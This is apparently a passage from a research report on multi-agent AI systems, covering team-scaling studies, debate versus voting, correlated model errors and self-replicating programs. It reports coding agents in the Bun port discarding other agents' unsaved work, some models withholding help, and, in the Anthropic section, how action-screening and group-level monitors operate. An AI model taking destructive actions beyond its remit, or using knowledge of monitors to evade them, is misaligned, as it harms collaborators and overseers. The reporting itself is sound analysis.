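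Other measurements also suggest that checking helps. Teams in which members or an orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. An orchestrator was especially good at preventing omissions: agents overlooked facts they had already established in 8.3% of centralised runs, compared with at least 15.8% of single-agent runs. Hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct contact between members, had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. These occurred in 12.4% of hybrid runs and 1.8% of centralised ones.

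### How far to trust the fitted equation

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to the 260 configurations to predict success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. They tested it on configurations left out of the fitting and got a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, which means the equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in results. An $R^2$ of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average.

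A value of 0.373 leaves about 63% of the variation unexplained, and the typical error is only about a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average. An equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The other 16 parameters, which include every measure of coordination, add 0.013. Each measure of coordination also takes only five values, one for each arrangement, so the equation can't be used to establish which measure causes the differences between arrangements.

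The equation ranks arrangements better than it predicts scores. Kim and colleagues report that it picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation did worse on newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with 56% success. They reached 39% to 44%, and centralised or decentralised teams did better with all three models. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the equation. They show that teams can gain a great deal on divisible tasks and lose a great deal on sequential ones, but they don't provide a way to calculate the effect on a new kind of work.

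### Whether better models need teams less

The equation is also the source of the study's best-known claim, that extra agents make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Two of its terms describe the effect of adding agents. Together they are

$$(0.040-0.236\,b)\,a$$

where $a$ rises with the number of agents and $b$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. More agents raise the predicted score as long as $b$ is below $0.040/0.236$, or about 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to roughly 45%, although the average itself was about 46%, so the threshold should be slightly higher than that.

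The threshold's exact location is very uncertain. The plausible range for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The effect itself is also in some doubt. Configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another, so 260 of them from six benchmarks provide much less information than 260 independent observations. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant ($p=0.105$). The result they describe as their most robust ($p=0.004$) is for a different term, and shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather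 than a universal principle.

Some of the raw results do fit the rule. On 20 software faults from SWE-bench Verified, the small model GPT-5 nano fixed one alone and seven as part of a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 14 alone and at most 11 in any team. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark. But chance probably produces some of this pattern. If a single agent scores low on 20 tasks through bad luck, almost any second attempt will look like an improvement. WorkBench is an exception, since decentralised teams outperformed single agents there even though single agents averaged 62.9%.

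The 45% threshold is a success rate on a particular task, so even if it were exact, better models could still need teams for harder tasks. As a model improves, its success rate on old tasks rises above the threshold, and people start to give it harder tasks on which it begins below. The three newer models all had the same score for general ability, higher than any model used to fit the equation, yet each still gained from a team on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%.

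For a fixed set of tasks, however, once one model does most of them well, a team has few failures left to correct and still has the overhead of coordination. This counts against the patchwork claim, because AGI at the level of a typical person is a fairly fixed standard. It matters much less for the many-AGIs claim, which concerns problems too hard for any single AGI.

### Larger teams and mixed teams

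Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents. Teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and then got worse. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents. The number of reasoning steps grew faster than team size. The fitted trend predicts about 157 steps for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left once a team grows beyond three or four.

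Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue, and varied only the number of agents. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size.

This is a doubtful measure of efficiency, because total token use rose with every increase in team size and was therefore lowest with one agent. A larger team would be worth the extra tokens if it built a better application or finished sooner, but the experiment on team size measured neither. Both studies found a turning point below ten agents, but the agreement means little because Kim and colleagues measured completed tasks and Wu and colleagues measured tokens per agent. Neither result provides much evidence about the best team size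 for a job that would take weeks and divides naturally into a thousand parts.

Wu and colleagues did measure quality when they tested their own design, in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. On five applications, it completed 84% of the required features on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an established multi-agent system, but used four times as many tokens. In a comparison with Claude Code, which they treated as a single agent, their system completed 85.7% of the features and Claude Code completed 82.0%. Their system used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer. Better organisation seems to have fixed much of what was wrong with MetaGPT, but the improved team performed only about as well as one capable agent.

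A patchwork would contain different kinds of agents, so mixed teams test that idea more directly. Kim and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. Compared with teams made up entirely of the stronger model, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, and decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. They attributed the decentralised teams' result mostly to the stronger members. In every model family they tried, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, so the orchestrator may need less general ability than Ngo expected. But these teams mixed levels of general ability and included no specialists, and the gaps of 2 to 5 points are small for a set of 100 tasks.

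### Why agents fail to cooperate

Some teams fail because the task is hard to divide, and others because their members cooperate badly. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment in which pairs of coding agents shared a job. According to Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, the best agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they work in pairs. She blames a lack of social skill rather than coding skill, and argues that current models don't reliably divide responsibilities, report progress or check one another's work as human teams do.

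*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates agents' willingness to help from their ability to divide work. In its simulation, agents could help each other at no loss to themselves and were explicitly told to cooperate. Among the eight language models tested, the more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative. The remedy depended on why a model failed. Explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the performance of models that were incompetent at the task, while a small reward for sharing helped models that could do the task but withheld help.

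These results undermine the expectation of Tomašev and colleagues that copies of one model will coordinate easily. Agents can fail to share information even when they have no competing interests. But simple rules and rewards helped considerably, so these failures may be due more to how developers have trained and organised agents so far than to any permanent limit.

### Sixty-four agents and a million lines of code

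Companies already run much larger groups of agents than these experiments did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Genewein and colleagues were referring to this project when they wrote about models translating a 500,000-line program. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so his account is a self-report from a company that sells the product involved.

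The translation took 11 days and about 50 workflows, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Each workflow was a loop in which some agents did a piece of work, others reviewed it, and others made corrections. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and saved the result as a guide for every agent to follow. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started work on all 1,448.

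Within about two minutes, the agents were disrupting one another. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unsaved changes. Sumner had the workflow prohibit those commands. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each.

Two more agents reviewed every change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, the compiler had accepted the new code, but a reviewer noticed that it would release a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

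According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the Rust version of Bun in about two days. None of it compiled at first, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours. Much of the remaining time was spent getting Bun's commands to run and its tests to pass. Even if extra agents had written the initial code instantly, the 11-day project would still have taken about nine days.

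The project was unusually well suited to a group. The Zig program specified exactly what the new one should do, and it was already divided into files. Bun's tests, which contain about a million checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Few projects start with such a precise specification or so many tests. The agents coordinated through the written guide and the shared code, so they had little need to talk to one another. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when he found recurring mistakes.

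Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. The programmer Willison (2026) examined his installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and found signs that it was running the new Rust version of Bun. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had released that version to its customers, though it doesn't establish how many faults the code contains. Anthropic also says that individual developers there used similar workflows to translate ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month.

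If all 64 agents worked without a break for the two days of writing, one agent would have needed about four months to write the same code. The port is good evidence that a group can save a lot of time on divisible work. It is much weaker evidence that a group can do work that no single member could do, because nobody reported a comparison with a single agent, and the agents were Claude models with different instructions. The written guide, the tests and the separate reviewers may have improved the quality of the code, but one agent could use the same guide and tests and start a fresh session for each review.

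### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

The largest figure for agents inside one company also comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports the company's claim that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. The figure doesn't show how many worked together. If every agent could exchange messages with every other, there would be about 450 million channels, so most agents probably worked alone or in small groups for different employees. Running 30,000 agents gives a company a lot of AI labour, but the agents don't necessarily form one collective.

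People still take part in all of this work. Anthropic says that in August Claude did not work with full autonomy in any of the areas measured but "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The article also describes a second system that looks for problems that develop slowly, including across several agents, which is a step towards the group-level monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues called for. This system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people review about 50 of them.

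## Pooling judgements: errors, diversity and debate

A group can benefit from having many members without dividing the task, by giving every member the same question and combining the answers, as a jury does. This takes little coordination, so it avoids most of the overhead of hand-offs, but it only helps if the members tend to make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each judge independently picks the right one with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100% as the group grows.

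If three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.7^3$, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3$, or 44.1%. The majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine judges this rises to 90.1%, and with 21 to 97.4%. Voting makes things worse if each judge is right less than half the time. For example, the majority of three judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

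For questions with more than two possible answers, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a version of the theorem in which the right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose a language model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. Sampling it many times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, will then almost always give the right answer. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win, and correcting the mistake takes a judge who doesn't share it.

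### What shared errors cost

Suppose $n$ judges each estimate some quantity. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$, so $n$ correlated judges are worth

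$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. If the correlation is 0.5, any number of judges is worth at most two independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 9 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
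| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. Suppose that judges who are right 70% of the time all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. The correlation between their errors is 0.5. A very large panel will be right on 70% of the first half and nearly all of the second, or about 85% overall, which is better than five independent judges would do. Two panels with the same average correlation can therefore differ substantially in accuracy, depending on how their shared errors are spread across the questions.

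### Hong and Page's theorem

If similar experts add so little to one another, a group of weaker but more varied members might do better. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem to this effect in 2004. In their model, which concerns search rather than voting, each solver improves a candidate solution as far as it can and passes it on, and the group stops when no member can improve it further.

In this invented example, four designs have values of 10, 40, 70 and 100. The table shows where each of three solvers ends up from each starting point.

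| Starting value | Solver X | Solver Y | Solver Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 70 | 100 | 40 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average result | 77.5 | 70 | 70 |

X is the best solver, but two copies of X get stuck at 70 just as one does. Y and Z are both worse than X, yet together they always reach 100, because each can improve on the designs where the other gets stuck.

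The theorem requires that no solver always finds the best solution, and that for any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the population can improve it. Under these and some technical conditions, a large enough group chosen at random will beat an equally large group of the best individual performers from a big enough pool. In such a pool, the best performers are all copies of the single best solver, so they get stuck in the same places. The random group is likely to include, for each of those places, a solver that can get past it.

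The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and treats them as an example of the misuse of mathematics. She objects mainly that the theorem has little content, because its conditions already assume that the best solver sometimes gets stuck and that somebody else can always help, and because its team of experts is really one expert repeated. She also argues that randomness, rather than diversity, accounts for much of the result.

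*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that Thompson's mathematical objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but that her discussion of randomisation has considerable value. Romaniega (2023) renewed the criticism, arguing that Page and the political theorist Hélène Landemore had misstated the theorem's hypotheses when they applied it.

A theorem can be valid and still say little about real groups, and I think Thompson is right about that much.

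In the example, if Y also got stuck at 40, the pair would average 70 and do worse than X. The model also assumes that every member can recognise a better solution. This is realistic when the solution is a program with good tests, but a lone member with the right answer would lose a vote.

### How alike language models are

Whether a group of language models resembles Y and Z or two copies of X depends on how often different models fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was about 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing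 for shared developers and architectures.

Even independent thinkers would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. An incorrect answer key would also make models that agree on the right answer appear to share an error. These figures therefore probably overstate how much of the agreement comes from similar training.

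*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a more practical test by comparing a panel with its best member. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but their errors were independent, the panel was right on about 94%.

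On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The items came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most people didn't choose. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 independent ones. It also finds that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

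Questions without a right answer are harder to assess. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

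*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison figure, about 0.11, came from responses to unrelated requests. Two responses to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

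Schaeffer and colleagues also note that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and that the original study collected no human answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who did compare models with people on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more alike. Prompts can reduce this sameness a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

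### Debate against repeated sampling

Voting leaves out the members' reasons. In a debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. One agent with a good argument could therefore persuade a mistaken majority. Researchers test this by comparing debate with self-consistency, which pools answers without discussion.

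A comparison of debate with voting has to account for the number of responses each uses, because every round of debate produces another set. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that a debate among copies of ChatGPT did slightly better than a vote over three responses, but significantly worse than a vote over as many responses as the debate had used.

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on seven benchmarks with five agents. The table gives average accuracy for two small models.

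| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat debate even though it used fewer responses, but with Qwen its lead came entirely from two tests of arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, Qwen averaged 70.3% with the best form of debate and 69.1% with voting. With Llama, voting also led on those five.

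Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent adds one to the count of every answer it sees. Say an agent has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and sees answers from five peers who are each right 60% of the time. On average it adds three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, which leaves its belief at nine out of fifteen, still 60%. The belief can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same.

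The proof depends on these agents counting answers and ignoring arguments. It shows that hearing other agents' conclusions doesn't help on average, but not whether hearing their reasons does. Debate could help when correct answers are easier to defend than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct responses more influence than misleading ones.

Later experiments mostly find small or inconsistent gains:

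- *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that adding agents improved accuracy, much as extra samples do, while adding rounds of debate reduced it.
- *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.
- *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) makes a more favourable claim in its title. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, describes equal-budget comparisons as mixed, with debate or other ways of combining answers ahead at some budgets and self-consistency at others.

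Whether debate outperforms repeated sampling can depend on the scoring rule. In one comparison in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), debate led by 11.2 percentage points when a question counted as wrong unless most of the samples matched word for word, but trailed by 2 points under a less strict rule.

Qian also measured whether debaters change their minds. Groups of two or three recent models discussed 50 questions about politics and society, and were told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in every type of group, members' first and last positions matched in more than 92% of comparisons. These questions have no correct answers, so keeping a position isn't a failure. But the tone of a debate is evidently a poor guide to whether anyone is changing position.

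### Debate inside one model

Reasoning models write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these traces work partly by simulating a conversation among different perspectives. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas co-wrote both this paper and the essay that claims intelligence is always collective, so the two aren't independent support for that claim.

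They collected reasoning traces for 8,262 problems and had another language model count four behaviours in each: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. They compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, controlling for the problem and trace length. Question-and-answer sequences were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's, and shifts of perspective were 21.3 points more common.

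The model that did the counting also estimated how many voices each trace contained. Kim, Lai and colleagues checked this on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. When there were two speakers, the model assigned words to the right one 82% of the time. Every debate had at least two participants, so the check doesn't measure how often the model would find several voices in one person's writing.

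To test whether conversation causes better reasoning, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. They used a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular kind of text, and picked one that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours increased.

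This is good evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. The surprise feature also made the model check its results more often, perhaps only because a word like "Oh!" prompts a check. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only part of the gain, but the rest could come from anything they didn't measure. Suppressing the feature reduced all four behaviours yet lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. If reasoning depended heavily on internal debate, accuracy would probably have fallen further.

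Their training experiments provide separate evidence. They rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters only for correct answers in the required format, and its reasoning traces gradually contained more questions and conflicts. In another test, they first trained models on worked solutions to the same problems, written either as dialogues or as monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model first trained on dialogues scored about 38%, and the one first trained on monologues scored 28%. After 150 steps, the corresponding Llama models scored 40% and 18%. Dialogue seems to be a useful format for learning to reason, at least in small models on simple tasks.

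A trace can read like a debate without being one, because a single network writes every line and each "speaker" has the same knowledge and can see everything the others have written. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Testing whether the voices make different errors would be more informative. If they all share a false belief, switching between them won't correct it, even if they appear to disagree sharply.

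### Whether the outer group is still needed

Calling a single model a collective changes little about what to expect from it, but the finding matters more for groups of copies of one model. If one model can produce objections and revise its answer within its own reasoning trace, discussion among its copies should add less, which fits the weak results for debate.

A group of models still offers parallel work, separate access to information and fresh reviewers, which a debate inside one model's reasoning trace can't provide. Members with different training can also correct some of each other's mistakes, although the results from panels of judges suggest that current models do this much less than their number implies.

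The correlation formula suggests that such a group should look for new members whose errors are unrelated to those of its existing members. A very large panel whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is worth two independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind will never raise that number. One additional judge, as accurate as each of the others but with unrelated errors, would raise it to three if the group gave that judge a third of the weight. A person, a measurement or a test of the finished work is more likely to provide that independence than another language model trained on similar text.

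## Programs that evolve

If programs make slightly altered copies of themselves, and a test of their finished work determines which copies survive, the programs can improve without anyone working out the improvements. The claim that general intelligence could arise undesigned extends this to computational substrates where programs compete for room to copy themselves, even where nobody supplies a test.

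### What keeps evolution going

Evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, and programs in a computer's memory can have all three. Copying errors make offspring differ from their parents, but offspring keep most of their parents' code. When memory or processor time runs short, programs that copy themselves faster crowd out the rest. Offspring can also be more complex than their parents, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how in the mid-twentieth century. A machine has to carry a description of itself and use it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as data to copy. If the copied description contains an error, the next machine built from it will be different and may be more complex.

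These ingredients don't guarantee much. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, looked back on 60 years of digital evolution and found that most systems soon settled into a state where nothing really new appeared. He calls evolution open-ended if new, surprising and sometimes more complex organisms keep appearing, and he argues that this has five requirements:

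- Individuals are robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
- The medium allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
- Individuals can produce offspring more complex than themselves.
- Mutations often lead from one workable individual to another that is at least about as fit.
- Something keeps driving change, such as competitors that are also evolving.

Taylor claims that these are sufficient as well as necessary, but he had no artificial system that met all five.

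Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition that also covers systems that don't evolve. They imagine an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the product at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

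$$\text{Novelty: for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability: } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \text{ whenever } t<t'<T$$

The first condition means that something harder to predict always lies ahead, and the second means that studying more of the past always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing static fails the first, because once the observer has learned that the picture is random noise, nothing gets harder to predict. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the second, because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one.

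A system can be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion variants of simulated tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. A system can also be open-ended without being general. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because human experts could learn from it and it kept finding strategies that beat them. However, it could only play Go.

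### Self-copying programs from random bytes

*Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, describes an experiment that starts with no organisms. The experiment uses BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, for example to move a pointer, copy a byte or repeat a loop, and the rest do nothing.

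The researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 ($2^{17}$) random programs. They repeatedly picked two, joined them end to end, ran the 128 bytes as a single program, then cut the result in half and put both halves back. Instructions and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can rewrite itself or its partner. Random mutation also changed a small share of the bytes. The researchers did not score the programs or reward any behaviour.

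At first, most interactions do little. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies itself over its partner. The copies do the same to their partners, and soon most of the soup consists of near-identical programs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, since copies compress much more than random bytes. About 40% of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 16,000 epochs, where an epoch is roughly one interaction for every program.

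To test whether mutation had produced the copiers, the researchers turned it off, and copiers still took over. To test whether working copiers had been present in the random starting soup, they ran soups for only 128 epochs. Takeovers were rare, even though a copier planted by hand could take over in that time.

What a medium can compute in theory is a poor guide to what will evolve in it. Copiers also appeared in versions of the language Forth and on an emulated Z80 processor, but not in SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. SUBLEQ can in principle compute anything that BFF can, and a person can write a copier in it. But copying takes a longer program in SUBLEQ, which may be why no copier arose by chance.

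The experiment shows that selection can start by itself. It begins when the first self-copying program appears, and programs then compete to copy themselves, even though nobody defined success. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

The step from copying to intelligence is much larger, and the paper leaves open whether such soups could develop more complex abilities. The programs compete to overwrite one another. Each has only 64 bytes, about as many characters as a short sentence, so any large growth in complexity would have to involve many programs working together.

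### Tierra and Avida

Two older systems started with programs that could already copy themselves, and they show what tends to happen next. The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction self-copying program by hand and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer he described in 1991. Its mutated descendants competed for memory and processor time. Some became parasites, which reproduced by using other programs' copying code, and some came to depend on one another.

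In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tested whether Tierra's programs became more complex. He measured complexity as roughly the number of instructions that affect a program's behaviour. Over a run of 6 billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared more than 3 billion instructions into the run had a complexity of only 34. Standish warns that the run was not especially long, but he also writes that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produce a rich variety of organisms at first and "ultimately peter out", probably because they exhaust a fairly simple environment.

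Avida's designers added rewards for tasks that the researcher chooses. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that a program that performs one of these tasks earns extra processor time and so reproduces faster. A common set of tasks consists of nine logic functions, which programs must build from a single basic operation. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that the hardest of these functions evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. Complex abilities can therefore evolve in a computer, but in that experiment they did so only when researchers had chosen to reward easier steps along the way.

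Competitors can provide some of the pressure to evolve complex functions instead. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes Avida populations with parasites, which can infect a host only if they perform a logic function that the host also performs. A host can therefore escape by evolving a function that its parasites lack, and this made complex functions evolve more readily. The researchers still chose the nine logic functions available, and a population that has evolved all nine has no new ones left to evolve.

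Taylor points to two further limits. In Tierra, the virtual processor that interprets the programs is fixed, so the rules for turning code into behaviour can't evolve. Tierra and Avida also prevent programs from writing to one another's memory, which protects programs from destruction but limits how they can interact. In BFF, any program can overwrite its partner, but the interpreter is fixed, as in Tierra.

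### Whether merging drives complexity

Agüera y Arcas thinks that mutation and selection alone leave out the main source of complexity, which is symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into a new one. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports a talk in which he called it the creative engine of evolution. The biologist Lynn Margulis championed symbiogenesis as an explanation of complex cells, whose energy-producing mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Agüera y Arcas treats living things as computers, so two that merge and cooperate form a parallel computer, and repeated mergers lead to the massively parallel computation of a brain. Evans and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, extend this to societies and argue that each past leap in intelligence came from the formation of a new social unit.

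*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the BFF soup with Nils Barricelli's much earlier simulations, in which simple interacting elements joined into larger structures that reproduced as a whole.

BFF now provides less support for the argument than it seemed to. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, developed a way in *BFF* to detect a replicator as soon as it appears, rather than when it takes over. They used it to compare the soup with a much simpler process that just generates new random programs and tests each one. They also varied how likely each byte was to appear.

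| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Interaction in the BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, bytes in the proportions that BFF produces | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, about half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

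The byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, so that a copy ends up in the right place. Knierim and colleagues say that the last method is about 25 times as efficient as the soup. Measured by the number of programs tested, as in the table, it is about 53 times as efficient.

Generating a program from scratch changes every byte, whereas a BFF interaction changes only 1% to 2% of them before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried mutating 1% of the bytes at a time. This took 440 million programs with all bytes equally likely and 19 million with BFF's own byte proportions, both much slower than the soup. Mutation was faster than the soup only when people chose the proportions. It then took 4.1 million programs, or about 1 million with the byte 64 included. Interaction therefore finds useful material, but a person who understands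 the language can do better with a simple rule.

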